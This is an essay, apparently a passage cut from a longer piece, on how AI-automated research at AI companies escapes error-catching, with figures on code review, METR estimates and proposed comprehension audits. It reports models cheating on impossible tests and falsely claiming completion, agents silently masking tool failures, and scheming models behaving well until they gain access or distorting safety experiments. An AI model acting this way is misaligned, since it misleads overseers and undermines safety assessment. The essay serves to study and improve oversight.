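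| | Software change | Mathematical lemma | Training method | Assessment that a model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone use it? | Yes, at once | Perhaps not for years | Yes, in the next model | Yes, when the company releases the model |
| Does the error show? | Crashes do, security holes may not | Only if it leads to a contradiction | Only if it lowers something the company measures | Only if the model misbehaves where people can see |
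| Can users trace it? | Usually | Usually | With difficulty | With difficulty |
| Soon enough? | Often | Often not | Usually, after the company has paid for the training | Perhaps not |
| Is failure tolerable? | Usually | Yes | Usually | Perhaps not |

Relying on later use to catch errors works best in software. If a website crashes an hour after an engineer changes the code, the version history shows what she changed and she can undo it. AI can also help trace a failure to its cause. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs at the company. Claude found the obscure debugging setting responsible in about two hours, which would normally have taken two or three days.

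Normal use doesn't reveal some faults. A change that exposes private data may work perfectly for every customer until someone exploits it. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of them before release. Expert engineers had missed these bugs, which were discovered only in use, so later use does expose errors that people miss. But this sample contains only bugs that caused an incident, so it can't show how many others are still in the code.

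A lemma is a minor theorem that mathematicians use to prove other theorems. A false lemma can support a conclusion that is plausible or even true, and then nothing seems wrong. Once a contradiction appears, mathematicians can see from the written proof what it depends on, and the mistake has probably hurt only the people who built on it.

Training methods are harder to judge because a large training run can combine many changes. Suppose nine of ten changes each raise a model's score by one point and the other lowers it by two. The score rises by seven, so the run looks like a success. To find the harmful change, a company might have to train the model ten more times, leaving out a different change each time.

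Later use can still reveal problems with a training result that looked good in small tests. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had taken about a week to close 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, a failure that was useful and affordable.

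A company relies on a safety assessment when it releases the model. If the assessment is wrong, the model may do serious harm before anyone discovers the error, and it may then be hard to tell which of many pieces of evidence misled the assessors.

### Research inside AI companies

AI companies already use their own models to do much of the work on the next ones. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its shared codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

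Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A reader's comment on Kwa's post about the figure helps explain why. If other tasks used to take half of the engineers' time, and every project still needed the same mix of work, faster coding could at most double the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that engineers now produce more code for each result, so reviewers have more to read for each one.

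Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, according to figures in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a broad request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can fill this role without understanding the work.

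Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and reports that code review has already become a new bottleneck at the company. If engineers spent the same time reviewing eight times as much code, each line would get an eighth of the attention. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. Staff also produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue, so later use will never test many of them.

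These are all the company's own figures, and some depend on its own models. For example, Anthropic used Claude to judge whether Claude's coding sessions had succeeded, and reported 76% success on the most open-ended tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* also says the company has reached its goal of an automated research intern, by its own measurements. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that evidence about such automation depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures.

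METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast by October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers, but considered that share very uncertain too.

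In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had also found that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little information about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed.

If models do improve twice as fast, researchers have half as long to find an error before a model of a given capability depends on it. Outsiders will also struggle to trace any mistake in METR's estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the details could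 show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason for secrecy, but the secrecy leaves the public relying on METR's judgement.

Code review in open-source projects can be studied without relying on company disclosures. Bodkin and colleagues analysed changes to AI projects from 224 organisations. Human reviewers looked at about 80% of the changes without detected AI use, roughly the same share as in early 2024. But by June 2026, their comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of the early-2024 rate for those changes, and to 36% for changes with traceable AI use.

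Over the same period, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Multiplying the two figures suggests that reviewers wrote 0% to 30% more comments than before, spread over nearly three times as much code. The calculation is rough because the figures cover different sets of changes. Better code may also need fewer comments. Still, the pattern resembles that at journals, where the number of reviews has held up better than the attention each submission gets.

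### Errors that reviewers are likely to miss

Alignment research aims to make AI models behave as their developers intend. Companies could hand more and more of this research to AI agents, with each generation of agents helping to assess the next. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that this could fail disastrously even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage anything.

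The research is meant to produce an *overall safety assessment*, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Making this estimate involves tasks that have no clear test of success and that people tend to judge badly, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small, harmless model shows about a far more capable one.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors in these tasks to be harder to spot than human ones, partly because developers train models to win human approval. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, 80 of which reviewers would notice. Training removes 90% of the noticeable errors and none of the others. That leaves 28 errors, 20 of which reviewers miss. The work is much better, but reviewers now miss 71% of its errors, up from 20%. A reviewer who finds few errors could easily trust the work too much.

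Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Future agents may rely on arguments that no human can follow. They may also invent their own measures of alignment, and a flaw in one would affect every study that used the measure. Later use would then spread the error without exposing it, because each new study would appear to succeed by the same flawed measure.

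The evidence so far mostly concerns cruder failures. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples to have finished. They acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. Their reasons for expecting subtler errors are plausible, but nobody has yet shown that reviewers miss more errors in AI-produced alignment research than in comparable human work.

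Their other main argument applies even if no individual study is wrong. An overall assessment combines many studies, which may share a weakness because the agents that produced them may have the same training. Similarly, AI checkers often have the same blind spots, and human reviewers share biases.

Suppose a company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that its next model is scheming. Ten papers each report a test that an honest model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time, and the model passes all ten. If the tests are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten papers rely on the same false assumption, and that a scheming model would then pass every test. The probability of scheming is then 9.2%, more than 90 times as high. If the model also passed the tests in another ninety papers that relied on the same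 assumption, the probability would fall only to 9.1%.

A company that has agents write a hundred papers could easily mistake the number of papers for strong evidence, even though the papers share assumptions. Those assumptions would be easier to find if the company based its assessment on a few key papers. But if an agent chose those papers, the company would have to trust its choice.

### Results that nobody can safely test by use

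In most fields, evidence eventually contradicts an overconfident assessment. The most direct test of whether a very capable model is safe would be to give it the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers therefore can't rely on trial and error to correct their most important mistakes.

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the AI Security Institute's alignment team, describes this as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a drug to a patient tests it directly, but the patient may die if the drug fails. A petri-dish experiment is safe but may not predict what happens in people. Research on AI capabilities usually faces a milder trade-off. For example, a developer who wants a model to make money can let it trade with a virtual account, then with a small real one. Benchmark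 scores will also eventually reveal a poor research idea.

Some alignment research can be tested safely. Researchers can check whether a monitoring system catches misbehaviour they have planted, or whether a training method makes today's models more honest. A company can also release a model to a few users with limited access before releasing it widely, which makes many failures tolerable. But a scheming model might behave well until it has enough access to do serious damage, so a limited release without incidents would be weak evidence of safety.

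Errors can also pass from one generation of models to the next if each model helps to assess its successor. If every assessment independently had a 2% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations would be 18%. After the first mistake, the chance of another in the next assessment would probably be higher than 2%, because a dangerous model would be helping with it.

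One reader of the note is reassured that AI has so far advanced in small, frequent steps. If each model differs only slightly from the last, experience with one should be a better guide to the next. This is a good reply if dangerous behaviour also develops gradually. It helps less if a model starts hiding its goals as soon as it can, because the last accurate test and the first misleading one could look much the same.

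In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith says he thinks much of alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science, where people can test an interpretation by making a new prediction and running another experiment. AI companies should therefore be able to automate it about as safely as they automate work in biology or physics, provided the AI isn't scheming. They could then use huge amounts of this research to improve how they evaluate everything else.

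For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields, who can't judge the theory themselves, can use the model to reach those results. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance help people find them. Or they could train a model on easy problems, see how well it does on harder ones that people can still mark, and use the pattern to predict its performance on problems nobody can mark.

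In each case, researchers can use trial and error because they would be testing the evaluation method instead of the dangerous model, and the method can fail without harming anyone. Companies also have a commercial reason to solve these problems because they need reliable evaluation for many other kinds of work.

Carlsmith acknowledges the limits of this approach. Some questions in alignment have no experiment that could settle them in time, and people have a poor record of resolving questions by argument alone. Every safety assessment relies partly on such argument, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence. He adds that a company can retry a failed training run but may not get a second chance after a flawed safety assessment, and that a scheming model could deliberately distort the results of experiments.

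Bowkis and colleagues propose similar experiments with completed research, so they and Carlsmith agree on much of what to do next. They disagree mainly about how much success on questions with known answers would show about questions without them. Carlsmith is more hopeful that the success would carry over. Bowkis and colleagues reply that existing methods for breaking a hard judgement into easier ones don't deal well with pieces of evidence that rest on the same hidden assumptions. That is a strong objection when applied to the final assessment, but it doesn't weaken the case for automating the experiments.

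### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors regularly test whether people at AI companies still understand the research they are responsible for. In a *comprehension audit*, the auditors choose a completed piece of work, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how a company trains its models. They then question the people who directed it and accepted the results.

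The meeting resembles an oral examination for a thesis and might last ninety minutes. The team gets too little notice to study for it, and may use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions. Together, the members must show that they thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and the decisions they made. They must also know the findings and the analysis well, but they don't have to explain why the model behaves as it does, since often nobody can.

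If the team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands the work. Repeated failures would lead to wider restrictions. Individuals would face no punishment, because people who fear for their jobs have more reason to bluff.

The table shows how many randomly chosen pieces of work auditors would have to examine to find at least one failure, depending on how common failures are.

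| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 9 | 17 |

These numbers hardly depend on how much work the company produces. Twenty-two audits would be about as likely to reveal a 10% failure rate among 20,000 pieces of work as among 500, which helps greatly when output grows faster than reviewers' time. But audits can't show which unexamined pieces are faulty. Even if all 22 teams passed, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as one in eight.

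Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month pilot with 22 audits would take two external auditors a total of about 1,000 hours and the company's staff 150 hours. That is roughly 45 auditor hours and seven staff hours per audit, not counting training the auditors and giving them access. A large AI company could easily afford this, but few outsiders have the expertise to do the work.

Nobody has run the pilot yet, so there is no evidence that auditors would agree on grades or detect rehearsed answers. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit independent evaluators, but neither has committed to testing what its staff understand. Evaluators may hesitate to fail a team just before an important release if they need the company's goodwill to keep their access.

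A comprehension audit tests whether a team understands its work, not whether the result is right. Bodkin and colleagues would not fail a team for an error of scientific judgement if the team understood what it had done. Such audits could still help later use expose errors, because someone who understands a component is more likely to recognise a strange result and trace its cause. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help became worse at understanding code and finding bugs in it. If that happens widely, companies will have fewer people who can trace a failure, while AI gives them more code to search.

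### When the users are AI agents

Much of the later use inside AI companies will come from other AI agents. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, saying that staff have "no choice but to ask another astra" (OpenAI's GPT-6 model) to read or use the first one's output. Another OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, writes that he barely looks at raw code any more. These are two people's impressions, but they fit the companies' figures.

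An agent's use of a result can test that result if something outside the agent determines whether the use succeeds. A faulty program can crash whether a person or an agent runs it, and the proof checker Lean rejects an invalid proof from either. If a thousand agents build on a piece of software and their programs keep failing because of the same fault, that is as good evidence of the fault as if a thousand people had found it. Agents may find such faults faster, since they can try far more uses.

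Later use of a result is much weaker evidence that it is correct if the only sign of success is that another agent accepts it. Copies of the same model may all share an assumption, so acceptance by twenty of them might add no more evidence than acceptance by one. Their papers would cite and agree with one another, and the finding would look well established even though no one had ever tested it against an outcome that could show it was wrong.

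Agents can also hide failures they run into when using earlier results. Suppose an agent builds on a faulty measurement tool, gets an impossible number and adds a line to its code that discards such values. Its program now runs, but the tool is still faulty and nobody has been told. People do this too, but an agent can do it hundreds of times a day. Models have also cheated on tests when they couldn't complete a task honestly. Use by agents can catch errors only if the agents report failures to whoever maintains the original result and someone acts on the reports.

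Companies could measure how well later use catches errors. Bodkin and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal for companies to study the defects they eventually find, including how serious each was, who or what had reviewed it and how long it took to discover. Such a study would cover only the errors that somebody found. To estimate the rest, a company could plant known errors in harmless internal results and count how many its agents expose through ordinary work, how many they work around and how many they pass on.
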